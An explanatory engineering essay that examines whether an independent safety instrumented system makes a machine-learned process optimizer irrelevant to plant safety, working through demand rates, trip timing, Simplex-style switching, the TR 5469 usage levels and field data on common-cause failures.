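# Does an Independent Safety System Make a Learned Process Optimizer's Behavior Irrelevant to Safety?

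## Background: control systems, trips, relief devices and learned optimizers

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and water utilities, refine, react, separate or treat materials in bulk. Much of what they contain is hot, flammable, toxic or under pressure, so engineers give them two separate sets of instruments and valves. One set runs the plant from minute to minute, and the other stops or vents it when something has gone badly wrong.

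Over roughly the last decade, engineers have begun to add machine-learned software to the first set. A learned optimizer is a controller or set-point optimizer whose policy or model comes from data rather than from rules or equations written by an engineer. People often argue that those responsible for safety need to know nothing about it, because the separate safety equipment will stop a dangerous excursion whatever caused it. Judging this irrelevance argument requires some knowledge of the equipment.

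### From the control loop to the emergency plan

The basic unit of control is the loop. In the heat exchanger example in E2G's *Engineering 101*, a primer from an engineering consultancy, a transmitter measures the outlet temperature, a controller compares it with the temperature the operator wants (the set point), and a valve adjusts the flow of the heating medium until the two agree. A large plant has many such loops. Together with the computers that coordinate them, they make up the control layer, which the standards call the "basic process control system". IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for protective instruments in process plants, defines this system as one that makes the process operate in the desired manner but performs no safety function with a rated integrity level.

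When a loop cannot hold its variable, an alarm sounds and an operator steps in. Alarms usually run on the same computers as the control layer, and IEC counts them as part of that layer. Operators are a fairly weak safeguard. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

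The safety instrumented system (SIS) comes next, with its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Most of the time it takes no visible action. Each protective action against one hazardous event is called a safety function. An example is closing a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. The resulting shutdown or isolation is called a trip, and it should leave the plant in a safe state, in which the hazardous event can no longer develop.

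Designers try to make trips fail safe. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), on particle accelerators, describes the usual rule, "de-energize to trip". Electrical power holds the plant in its running state, so a cut cable or a power failure shuts it down instead of removing the protection unnoticed. HSE classes isolating a plant or removing its power as a passive action. Some safe states are harder to reach because they require an active one, such as injecting an inhibitor into a reaction or starting emergency cooling, which works only while its supply of power, air or water lasts.

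Relief devices back up the trips. In an ordinary relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure beneath is high enough to lift it. A bursting disc is a thin membrane that tears at a set pressure. Neither needs a signal or any logic, as E2G points out, so a software error cannot keep either one closed. However, relief devices deal only with pressure, and they do so by releasing the contents to a flare or to the open air.

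If material escapes anyway, only containment and emergency response remain to limit the harm. Containment includes fire walls and the dike around a tank (a bund, in British usage), and emergency response includes evacuating the site and perhaps the neighborhood. Any measure in this sequence counts as a protection layer if an assessor can credit it, independently of the others, with stopping a scenario before it causes harm.

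### Learned optimizers and where they act

A learned optimizer belongs to the control layer. It acts on the plant through the ordinary loops and valves, regardless of how it acquired its policy, and IEC's definition covers it as long as nobody credits it with a safety function.

Many learned optimizers come from reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, observes the cost that follows (energy burned, say, or distance from a target quality) and gradually forms a policy, which is a rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the task as a search for the policy that minimizes the expected sum of costs over a run. Two kinds of limit apply. Each action must be one that the valves can carry out, and each state must satisfy

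P[x(t) ∈ X(t)] ≥ 1 − δ(t)

where x(t) is the state of the plant at time t, X(t) is the set of acceptable states and δ(t) is the chance of leaving that set which the designer is willing to accept. So even on paper the operating limits can enter as probabilities. Bloor and colleagues add that the usual framework for learning under constraints satisfies them only in expectation, meaning on average over many runs, and that this is typically not enough for engineering systems.

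Other designs keep a conventional optimizer but replace its model. Model predictive control, a standard technique in large plants, uses a model of the process to calculate the best sequence of moves over the next stretch of time, makes the first move, and then recalculates. A neural network trained on plant records can replace the equations usually used as the model. The optimizer still calculates each move and can keep variables within explicit limits, but only as well as the network predicts those variables.

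Bloor and colleagues find learned optimizers at several levels of the control layer. At the lowest level, they tune the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard loop algorithm, which makes corrections based on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Some researchers build the PID form into the neural network. At a higher level, a learned policy chooses set points to follow electricity prices or demand. In one hybrid design, a learned policy sets the economic schedule and a model predictive controller carries it out within the plant's constraints. In another, reinforcement learning corrects the predictive model's parameters, for example as a catalyst loses activity.

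Practitioners have been less enthusiastic than researchers about using deep reinforcement learning at the lowest level of control. In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak say it is unlikely to replace PID or model predictive control. They see more use for it in tuning controllers, managing plant-wide disturbances such as weather changes, and advising operators during upsets.

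In that last use, closed-loop control, the software writes the new set point or valve position itself, while the operator watches and can switch it off. An advisory system only shows a recommendation on a screen, and an operator decides whether to enter it. The difference matters for safety because a person can check the advice before it affects the plant, though it is hard to say how good that check is. HSE's one-in-ten figure describes someone answering an alarm, and noticing that a plausible recommendation is wrong is a different task, probably a harder one.

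### What "independent" means

Several protection layers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Process Improvement Institute (2020), a process safety consultancy, requires that no single failure disable two layers and that the event that starts the excursion disable none of them. A layer includes everything it needs to act, even the root valve (the small block valve between the vessel and the pressure instrument) and the thin tubing that carries the pressure to the instrument. If two transmitters share a root valve and a technician forgets to reopen it, neither can measure the vessel pressure.

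The same test applies inside the control layer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reproduces the IEC's guidance on applying its standard, describes a scenario that begins with a faulty flow loop. To claim credit for a pressure loop that would catch the fault, an engineer has to wire the pressure transmitter to a separate controller that moves a separate valve, such as a vent to the flare. Even then, a control layer that does not meet the safety standard may count only for a risk reduction factor of less than ten.

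Separate units can still fail together if they are alike. Carrone recalls the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when the active guidance unit shut down because its software tried to convert a number that was too large. The backup, which had identical hardware and software, had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels or layers at once. HSE's list of things to look for includes shared power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff.

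A trip stays independent of a learned optimizer if the two share none of these things. For example, if both use the same pressure transmitter and it drifts low, the optimizer will raise the pressure, and the trip will not activate because the reading is still normal.

### Demands, proof tests and integrity levels

A demand occurs when the plant reaches a state where a protection layer must act, and the demand rate (D) is the number of demands per year. Control failures are an important source of demands. The Bureau of Indian Standards also lists start-up, shutdown, maintenance errors, manual intervention and the loss of services such as cooling water or power. HSE calls operation low-demand when a safety function has to act no more than once a year, and most safety functions in process plants operate this way.

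Safety equipment can go years without having to act, so it can break without anyone noticing. Technicians therefore run proof tests, exercising the function at fixed intervals to reveal hidden failures. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that the layer does not act when needed. Engineers estimate it from the proof test interval (τ) and the dangerous undetected failure rate (λ), which is how often per year the function fails unnoticed in a way that stops it from acting.

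A safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) is the band that its required PFD falls into. The figures below come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from The 61508 Association, an industry group.

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
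| 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, and the valves tend to contribute most of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The 61508 Association gives the example of a pressure trip with three transmitters, two of which must agree, and two shut-off valves, either of which is sufficient. Its PFD is 0.00129, in the SIL 2 band, and the valves contribute about four-fifths of it.

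### The vessel, and two senses of "safety-irrelevant"

The example throughout is a vessel that holds gas under pressure. About once in ten years, the control layer fails to control the pressure and it climbs past the trip point, so D = 0.1 a year. The high-pressure trip has a λ of 0.02 a year, or one hidden failure in fifty years, and technicians test it every year (τ = 1). Its PFD is therefore 0.01, half of λ times τ. A relief valve, also with a PFD of 0.01, backs up the trip. The owner will tolerate a rupture frequency of 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years. At that rate, a company with a thousand such vessels would expect one rupture a century.

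These figures are typical. HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate below 0.00001 an hour for a control system outside the safety standards. That is about 0.09 failures a year, so a demand every ten years is close to the best that an assessor may assume. The relief valve's figure is the one that AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses for screening in its book on protection layers. It assumes a sound design basis and proper inspection and maintenance, and the values that AIChE collected from literature and industry range from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The trip's PFD of exactly 0.01 is the lowest that the table allows for SIL 1, although E2G specifies SIL 2 in a case that calls for a risk reduction of about 100.

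An engineer checks the vessel with layer of protection analysis, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD of each independent layer and comparing the result with the tolerable frequency. Here the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year. The vessel exactly meets its target, provided that the two layers are independent of each other and of whatever raised the pressure.

Calling the software that sets this vessel's pressure "safety-irrelevant" can mean that the software cannot cause harm. Evidence for that would have to be close to a proof, for example that the vessel's walls can withstand the highest pressure the feed could ever produce, so that no set point or valve position leads to a rupture. The term can also mean that the software cannot raise the risk above the tolerable level. That is a claim about frequencies, so it needs estimates of how often demands arise with the software running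 and how reliable each layer is in its present state of repair. It also depends on which hazardous events the layers cover at all.

Carrone describes how safety engineering stopped classing systems as simply safe or unsafe and began to treat safety as a continuous scale of risk. The integrity levels in the table reflect the later view. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 can help support a claim that risk is tolerable, but it cannot show that harm is impossible, because it is rated to fail on one demand in a hundred.

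## The argument that the optimizer's behavior does not matter

Written out in full, the irrelevance argument has five premises:

1. The safety system is independent. The optimizer cannot change its settings or block its valves, and no single fault disables both.
2. The safety system covers every serious hazard that the control layer could bring about.
3. It acts in time, so the plant reaches a safe state before the hazardous event.
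4. It works every time the plant needs it.
5. Nothing that the optimizer does can make any of the other four premises false.

It follows that no behavior of the optimizer can cause serious harm, so those responsible for safety can ignore how it works.

The conclusion follows from the five premises. If they all hold, every dangerous excursion ends in a trip or an open relief valve, however many there are. Even a thousand trips a year would injure nobody, although they would ruin the business.

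As worded, however, premise 4 is false of any real equipment, including the example vessel's trip. A careful defender will therefore say that the safety system works as often as its rating requires, and will conclude only that the risk stays tolerable. But an optimizer that doubles the demand rate doubles the vessel's rupture frequency, even if both layers perform exactly as rated. So the defender must add that the optimizer does not cause more demands than the designers assumed, which is a claim about the optimizer's behavior.

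### The case for ignoring the optimizer

The argument is still good in several respects. A trip responds to the state of the plant, not to what caused it. It closes the same valve whether the pressure in the vessel reached the trip point because a valve stuck, an operator typed the wrong set point or a neural network made a poor prediction. The engineer who designs the trip needs to know how strong the vessel is, how fast the pressure can rise and how quickly the valve closes. She does not need the optimizer's training data or have to repeat her work each time someone retrains the optimizer.

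A trip is also simple enough to check. Its logic compares a reading with a limit, and a technician can test the whole chain by applying pressure to the transmitter and watching the valve. Nobody can test a large neural network in this way. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts unchanged the guidance in Technical Report 5469 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. It acknowledges that it is hard to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do and hard to guarantee their performance, and that a model that keeps learning drifts away from the behavior engineers tested. If the optimizer is so much harder to check than the trip, it makes sense to spend the effort on the trip.

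There is also precedent for relying on controllers that nobody has proved safe. Plants already do so, and HSE's figures allow for occasional failures by both operators and ordinary control systems. Nobody asks for proof that an operator will never open the wrong valve, so by this reasoning nobody should ask for a similar proof about an optimizer.

The precedent is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one above. Operators' behavior still matters to plants, which train them, write procedures for them and design alarms around them, and HSE's figure for operators depends on how well a plant does this. Likewise, the control system's failure rate enters the vessel's calculation as the demand rate of 0.1 a year. The precedent supports running a plant on an untrusted controller when someone has a defensible estimate of how often it errs and has sized the protection layers to match.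 Long experience supports such estimates for pressure loops and operators, but a newly trained optimizer has no such record.

### Simplex, shielding and safety filters

Computer scientists have formalized the argument and stated more exactly when an untrusted controller is harmless. Lui Sha set out this version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes a design that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, combining the features of the first with the safety of the second.

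Sha illustrates this with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unproven routine sorts the list first, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it is not, a slow routine that has been proven correct sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the first routine does, and would be even if a person did the first sort by hand.

The sorting program can discard a bad result before anyone uses it, but in a plant, the pressure has already risen by the time a transmitter shows that a valve move was a mistake. The backup has to start from whatever state the untrusted controller has left the plant in, and in some states no backup can help.

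Sha's architecture, Simplex, deals with this by switching early. It pairs the untrusted advanced controller with a verified backup controller, and a decision module chooses which of the two acts on the plant. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a way to keep the plant in a process-control system under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs, and cites machine learning as one reason such techniques matter more than before. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor does not have to predict the pupil's mistakes, but she does have to brake while there is still room to stop.

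*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions that make "still room" precise. The admissible states (A) are those that satisfy every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states (R) are a subset of A: if the backup takes over in any of them, the system stays in R from then on. Now let G be the part of R in which the decision module leaves the untrusted controller in charge, and let T be the time between one check and the next. The untrusted controller is harmless if

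Reach(G, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(G, T) contains every state that the plant can get to from G within time T, under any action that the untrusted controller could possibly take. In words, from every state it can reach before the switch, the backup must still lead to safety.

Suppose the plant starts in G. At each check, it is either still in G or has left G but is still in R. If it is still in G, the condition guarantees that it stays in R until the next check. If it has left G, the backup takes over and keeps it in R. So the plant never leaves R, which lies inside A. The proof makes no assumption about the untrusted controller, because the condition already allows for everything it could do.

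This amounts to a proof that premises 2 and 3 lead to safety for the hazards that A describes. It assumes premises 1 and 4. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision module execute in every control cycle, and that a fault that crashes either of them in the operating system leaves the plant unprotected. The proof relies on similar assumptions each time control switches. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the system is stable under the backup before it hands control back. A bad controller can then cause repeated switches, all of which the proof treats as equally safe. In a plant, each switch depends on a valve that may have stuck since its last test.

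Finding R is the hard part in practice. For a single pressure it takes one subtraction, but a plant may have dozens of interacting variables. Earlier Simplex designs, which *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reviews, confine the untrusted controller to an ellipsoid in the state space. Variants of Simplex allow for bounded errors in the plant model or for network delays. Another approach computes the reachable states a short time ahead while the system runs. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the way designers characterize the recoverable region constrains the switching logic. A cautious region leads to unnecessary switches, and a generous one can make the switch happen too late.

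Researchers in reinforcement learning developed a similar idea called shielding, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers write a safety specification and derive from it a program, the shield, that blocks or corrects any action that would violate the specification. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) applies shields to Markov decision processes, systems in which the next state depends partly on chance. The guarantee there concerns the probability of staying safe.

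A predictive safety filter works much like model predictive control. At each step, it uses a model of the plant to check whether a sequence of backup moves could still reach a known safe state after the untrusted controller's proposed action. If so, the action goes through. If not, the filter changes the action just enough to make such a sequence possible. These corrections are gentler than a shutdown, but filters can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth near the limit.

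An ordinary trip is the crudest of these mechanisms. It uses only the measured state, whereas shields and predictive filters must read the optimizer's proposed action, and filters also need a good model of the plant. A trip corresponds to the simplest switching rule in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin (the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks) and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. Its crudeness makes it easy to verify and hard to fool. But the margin has to cover the worst move the optimizer could make, because a trip cannot distinguish a bad move from a good one until the pressure has changed.

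### A vessel with a slow valve

Suppose the example vessel can withstand 120 bar and its trip point is 100 bar. The trip checks the pressure once a second, and the feed valve takes five seconds to close once tripped. To be cautious, assume gas flows in at the full rate until the valve is completely shut. Let r be the rate of pressure rise in bar per second.

The admissible pressures are those up to 120 bar. The pressure rises by 5r while the valve closes, so the valve must start closing at or below 120 − 5r, which is the edge of the recoverable region while the valve is still open. The pressure can rise by another r in the second that may pass between checks, so the trip point must be no higher than 120 − 6r. With the trip at 100 bar, the pressure peaks at 100 + 6r in the worst case.

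| Rate of rise (bar/s) | Valve must start to close by (bar) | Highest safe trip point (bar) | Worst peak with the trip at 100 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 114 | 106 |
| 2 | 110 | 108 | 112 |
| 3 | 105 | 102 | 118 |
| 4 | 100 | 96 | 124 |

At 2 bar per second the trip has 8 bar to spare. At 4 it is too late, although every part of it has worked perfectly, and only the relief valve is left. The changeover comes at 20/6, or about 3.3 bar per second. (If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, the peak at 4 bar per second would be only 114 bar. An engineer would need good data on the valve before relying on that.)

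This calculation is the strongest form of the irrelevance argument because it does not include the optimizer. The optimizer may determine when the pressure reaches 100 bar, but the peak depends only on the trip point, the delay and the rate of rise.

The argument then depends on where the figure for r came from. If r is the rate with the feed valve fully open and the supply at its highest pressure, the equipment sets the limit and no software can exceed it. But suppose the engineer took r = 2 from plant records in which the old controller never opened the valve more than halfway. Then r describes only how the old controller behaved. A learned optimizer that finds some advantage in opening the valve fully could raise the rate to 4, and its behavior would make premise 3 false. Starting from 80 bar, the process safety time (the time from the start of the excursion to the hazardous event if nothing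 intervenes) would fall from twenty seconds to ten.

Before relying on the argument, an engineer has to review the design basis of each trip to see whether its worst case is set by the limits of the equipment or by those of the operators or controller that used to run it. This is tedious but feasible, and it doesn't require examining the neural network's internals.

### Usage levels in the standards

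Standards bodies have considered the arrangement that the irrelevance argument describes. The scope of TR 5469 includes the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment under AI control, and its design patterns resemble the formal methods. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the draft, lists three of these patterns. The first, which is essentially Simplex, is a back-up function without AI, possibly just a "fail-safe null action", that takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The second is a supervisor that confines the AI to a safe subset of actions, as a shield does. The third, for cases where neither is available, is to compare the outputs of several different learned models.

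The report classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how the AI relates to a safety function. The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

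| Usage level | Relation to the safety function | Class III technology | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | AI inside the safety-related system | No known way to assure it | No |
| B1, B2 | AI used only to develop that system | No known way to assure it | No |
| C | AI outside the function, with an indirect impact on it | No known way to assure it | No |
| D | AI outside the function, with no impact on it | Existing safety concepts suffice | Possible |

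An optimizer is irrelevant to safety only if it qualifies for level D, which is for AI that is outside the safety function and has "no impact on the safety function due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Level C is for AI that is not part of a safety function "but can have an indirect impact on the function". The example given for level C is an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system", which largely decides the question for process plants. An optimizer whose only effect on the safety system is to add demands therefore belongs at level C, even if it shares no wire, sensor or computer with the trip.

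The example counts more frequent demands as an impact on the function, even if the trip itself is unchanged. This makes engineering sense, because two systems that share no electronics can still affect each other through the vessel. The report illustrates level D with a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that stops programs on one computer from interfering with each other. No such barrier separates an optimizer from a trip when both respond to the same gas. Even level D requires "behaviour control" as well as segregation, which fits poorly with the claim that behavior does not matter.

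ISO and IEC present the scheme as an example classification in an informative, non-binding document. Steimers and Bömer criticized the draft in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardization. They pointed out that the usage levels take no account of the actual risk from the whole system. An optimizer that sets fan speeds in a warehouse and one that feeds a chlorine reactor could both be at level C. They also found it odd to grade AI by its compliance with safety standards that do not yet address AI. Both criticisms seem fair, but neither affects the reason for separating level C from level D.

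A stronger successor is in development. ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will be a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO and IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on April 11, 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, describes a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety. The German standards body DIN's entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, gives the scope of the first part, which again includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI but will now set requirements for them.

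### The hydrogen-bunkering design

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) is a good test of how broadly a level D classification can apply. It proposes an AI system for refueling ships with compressed hydrogen, a process called bunkering. The danger is a leak into the small enclosed space where the fuel line meets the ship's tank, because hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4 to 75 percent. When a sensor, or a voting group of sensors, detects hydrogen above 4 percent, an emergency shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves and stops the pumps.

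The AI is meant to give earlier warning. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. If the forecast approaches the limit, a display recommends measures such as slowing the transfer or turning on ventilation, and an operator decides whether to act.

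Flehmig and colleagues place this AI at level D, based on their own interpretation of TR 5469, but level C seems to fit better. The system is meant to let operators act early and so avoid shutdowns. Fewer shutdowns mean a lower demand rate, which is the example TR 5469 gives under level C. A note to that level also covers AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk, which nearly describes this design.

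The forecasts could raise the demand rate too. The networks severely underestimate leaks above 1 gram per second, for which there was little training data, so the operator is most likely to see a reassuring forecast when the leak is worst. Across the test data, the forecast concentration was wrong by about 2.5 percentage points on average when it relied on the estimated leak rate. That error is large relative to a 4 percent threshold, although some measured concentrations were above 25 percent. Flehmig and colleagues recognize the problem and rely on the independent shutdown to contain it. They also call the work a proof of concept, tested on 32 releases and simulations in a simple channel and not on a ship.

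The design feeds the AI copies of the shutdown system's own sensor readings. If the copying runs strictly one way, a fault in the AI cannot reach the shutdown system, but a sensor fault still affects both. This is tolerable if the AI only advises, because a low reading does not cause a leak, and harm requires a leak and a sensor fault at the same time.

If an optimizer controls the valves and shares a pressure transmitter with the trip, it will raise the pressure as the transmitter's reading drifts low. If such drift accounts for a tenth of the hidden failures in the example vessel's trip, it occurs 0.002 times a year. Each drift that goes far enough creates a demand when the trip is already out of action, leaving only the relief valve to prevent a rupture. The rupture frequency from this cause alone is 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 a year, twice what the owner will tolerate from all causes together.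 An ordinary pressure controller on a shared transmitter would do the same, so the problem comes from the shared transmitter rather than from learning. But letting both systems read the same inputs is fairly safe only when the optimizer gives advice and does not control the valves.

Flehmig and colleagues do not extend their classification to software that acts on the plant, and they give the underestimated leaks as a reason why the AI must remain advisory. Part of their design would still carry over to an optimizer that moves valves, namely a separate shutdown system that contains no AI and meets its required reliability without help. But without an operator between the forecast and the valve, most of the case for level D would be gone. The optimizer would then also lose the freedom to keep learning during operation, which Flehmig and colleagues count among that level's advantages.

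Such an optimizer could still qualify for level D if something outside it, such as a fixed limit on its set points, kept it from changing the demand rate. Its owner would have to show that the limit does this, with evidence of how the plant behaves when the optimizer holds its set points at the limit.

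## What a safety function's limited reliability leaves over

Suppose an optimizer meets every condition discussed so far: it shares no sensor, valve or computer with the safety system, and the trip acts early enough. The fourth premise is that the safety system works every time the plant needs it. Real equipment falls short of this, and engineers can estimate by how much.

### One channel

We can model the vessel's high-pressure trip as a single channel with one transmitter, one logic unit and one valve. It fails at a constant rate λ, and nobody notices the failure until the next proof test. If the last test was t years ago, the probability that the trip has failed since then is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. So the probability starts at zero after each test and climbs in a nearly straight line to about λτ just before the next one, where τ is the time between tests.

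A demand may come at any moment in that interval. The chance that it meets a dead trip is therefore the average height of the line:

PFD ≈ (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt (from 0 to τ) = (1/τ) × λτ²/2 = λτ/2

With λ = 0.02 and τ = 1, this gives the 0.01 used for the vessel (0.0099 without the straight-line approximation). SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, explains the result in terms of time. A hidden failure lasts half a test interval on average. The vessel's trip has 0.02 hidden failures a year, each lasting about six months, so it is out of action 1 percent of the time.

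The probability varies widely around this average. On the day before the annual test, it is 0.02, twice the rated figure. SINTEF notes that a function can meet its target on average but miss it for part of every test interval.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, give a version for imperfect tests. If the routine test reveals only a fraction C of the hidden failures, and the rest stay until a complete overhaul every T years, then

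PFD ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

Suppose the vessel's annual test finds 90 percent of failures and a complete overhaul takes place every ten years. The PFD is then 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019, almost double. The 10 percent of failures that the test misses account for more than half of it.

### Two channels and a shared cause

The obvious remedy is a second channel, so that either one can trip the plant alone. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λτ)²/3, or 0.00013 for the vessel. This is a third more than the square of 0.01, because both channels' failure probabilities are highest at the same time, late in the interval.

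Channels seldom fail quite independently. The usual way to allow for this is to split the failure rate with a fraction β. Failures that hit one channel alone occur at the rate (1 − β)λ, and failures that disable both occur at the rate βλ. The shared failures behave like those of a single channel, so

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 0.1, the independent part of the PFD is 0.00011 and the shared part is 0.001, for a total of about 0.0011, nine-tenths of which comes from the shared cause. The second channel therefore reduces the PFD by a factor of 9, rather than the factor of 75 that truly independent channels would give.

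Halving λ with better components or testing twice as often divides the independent part by four but the shared part only by two, so the shared cause dominates even more. A third channel helps a little if any one of the three can trip the plant, in which case Ottermo and colleagues multiply β by 0.5. They multiply it by 2 if two of the three must agree, a common arrangement because it prevents one faulty transmitter from shutting the plant down.

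### Why valves and sensors matter more than logic

The logic unit is a computer that tests itself continually. If a self-test finds a dangerous fault within a minute, the safety function is unavailable for that minute plus the repair time. A shutdown valve that has seized open looks like a healthy one until someone tries to close it, so with annual tests the fault goes undetected for six months on average. Valves are also exposed to weather and process fluid, so they corrode, freeze and collect dirt.

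Transmitters fall between the two. Their readings change constantly, so a frozen signal may be noticeable, especially when compared with a second instrument's reading. Ottermo and colleagues estimate that automatic diagnostics catch 65 percent of a pressure transmitter's dangerous failures.

The evidence on logic units is weaker than the evidence on valves. Ottermo and colleagues had little operating data for logic units and relied heavily on expert judgment and manufacturers' figures. Logic is usually assumed to contribute little to a safety function's probability of failure. This is plausible given the self-tests, but they check for broken hardware and will not detect a limit that someone programmed incorrectly.

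### Failures in the field

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. They worked with the operators' specialists to classify each failure. The table gives their counts of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had not revealed. The yearly rates are those counts divided by the operating time.

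| Equipment | Number in service | Hidden dangerous failures | Failures per unit per year | β assumed in 2013 | β suggested from the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 0.097 | 5% | 12% |
| Relief valves | 2,356 | 148 | 0.017 | 5% | 11% |
| Pressure transmitters | 917 | 44 | 0.012 | 6% | 15% |
| Level transmitters | 346 | 54 | 0.038 | 6% | 15% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 0.010 | 7% | 15% |

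The shutdown valves had 0.097 failures per valve per year. With one test a year, that gives a single valve a PFD of about 0.05, five times the PFD allowed for the example vessel's whole trip. More than half of these failures were valves that closed too slowly. In the example vessel, where the pressure rises at 2 bar per second, a valve that takes more than nine seconds to close instead of five lets the pressure pass 120 bar, so it fails to protect the vessel.

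The relief valves performed about as well as assumed for the vessel. With yearly testing, their PFD would be about 0.009, close to the AIChE screening figure of 0.01, but testing every two years would double their PFD. Hauge and colleagues counted a relief valve as failed if it had not opened by 120 percent of its set pressure. At some sites, technicians listened for the valve to open and recorded a failure when noise left them unsure, so the true failure rate may be somewhat lower.

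Averages like these can mislead about a particular plant. The handbook by Ottermo and colleagues, which uses data from 54 facilities and seven operators, estimates 1.9 hidden failures per million hours for level transmitters, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.4. The rates at individual facilities range from 1.1 to 7.2. Some of that variation is chance, since the highest rate comes from only two failures, but the handbook also gives real causes, such as liquids whose density varies in ways the instrument's calibration doesn't allow for. For pressure transmitters, its rate is about a third of the one in the table. An assessor who applies a handbook average to one site could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

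The shared fraction is less certain still. Among the shutdown valves, 68 of the 279 failures belonged to just 12 shared events. Nineteen valves closed too slowly because of the same poorly designed hydraulic connections. Eleven were of a type that opens on failure, installed where the plant needed valves that close. Hauge and colleagues tried three ways of turning such counts into β and got 10, 16 and 24 percent for these valves before settling on 12. Between installations, the estimate ran from 5 to 40 percent. Here is what that range does to a pair of channels with the vessel's λ and τ:

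| β | Source of the figure | PFD of the pair | Part due to the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent channels | 0.00013 | None |
| 5% | Design handbook of 2013, and the best installation | 0.0006 | 81% |
| 12% | Suggested average | 0.0013 | 92% |
| 40% | Worst installation | 0.0040 | 99% |

With β at 5 percent, the pair falls in the SIL 3 band, but at the suggested average it drops to SIL 2 with the same valves and test schedule. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. They also found that plants had often not recorded multiple failures as having a common cause, even when the same fault recurred across tests, so other databases may understate β.

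### Failures that no test interval fixes

The rate λ suits equipment that wears out or breaks at unpredictable times. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance, and it happens whenever the conditions that expose the mistake occur. If someone had set the vessel's trip at 130 bar instead of 100, the trip's probability of failure on a high-pressure demand would be 1, because the vessel can withstand only 120 bar. Weekly tests would not catch the error if the test procedure also specified 130 bar.

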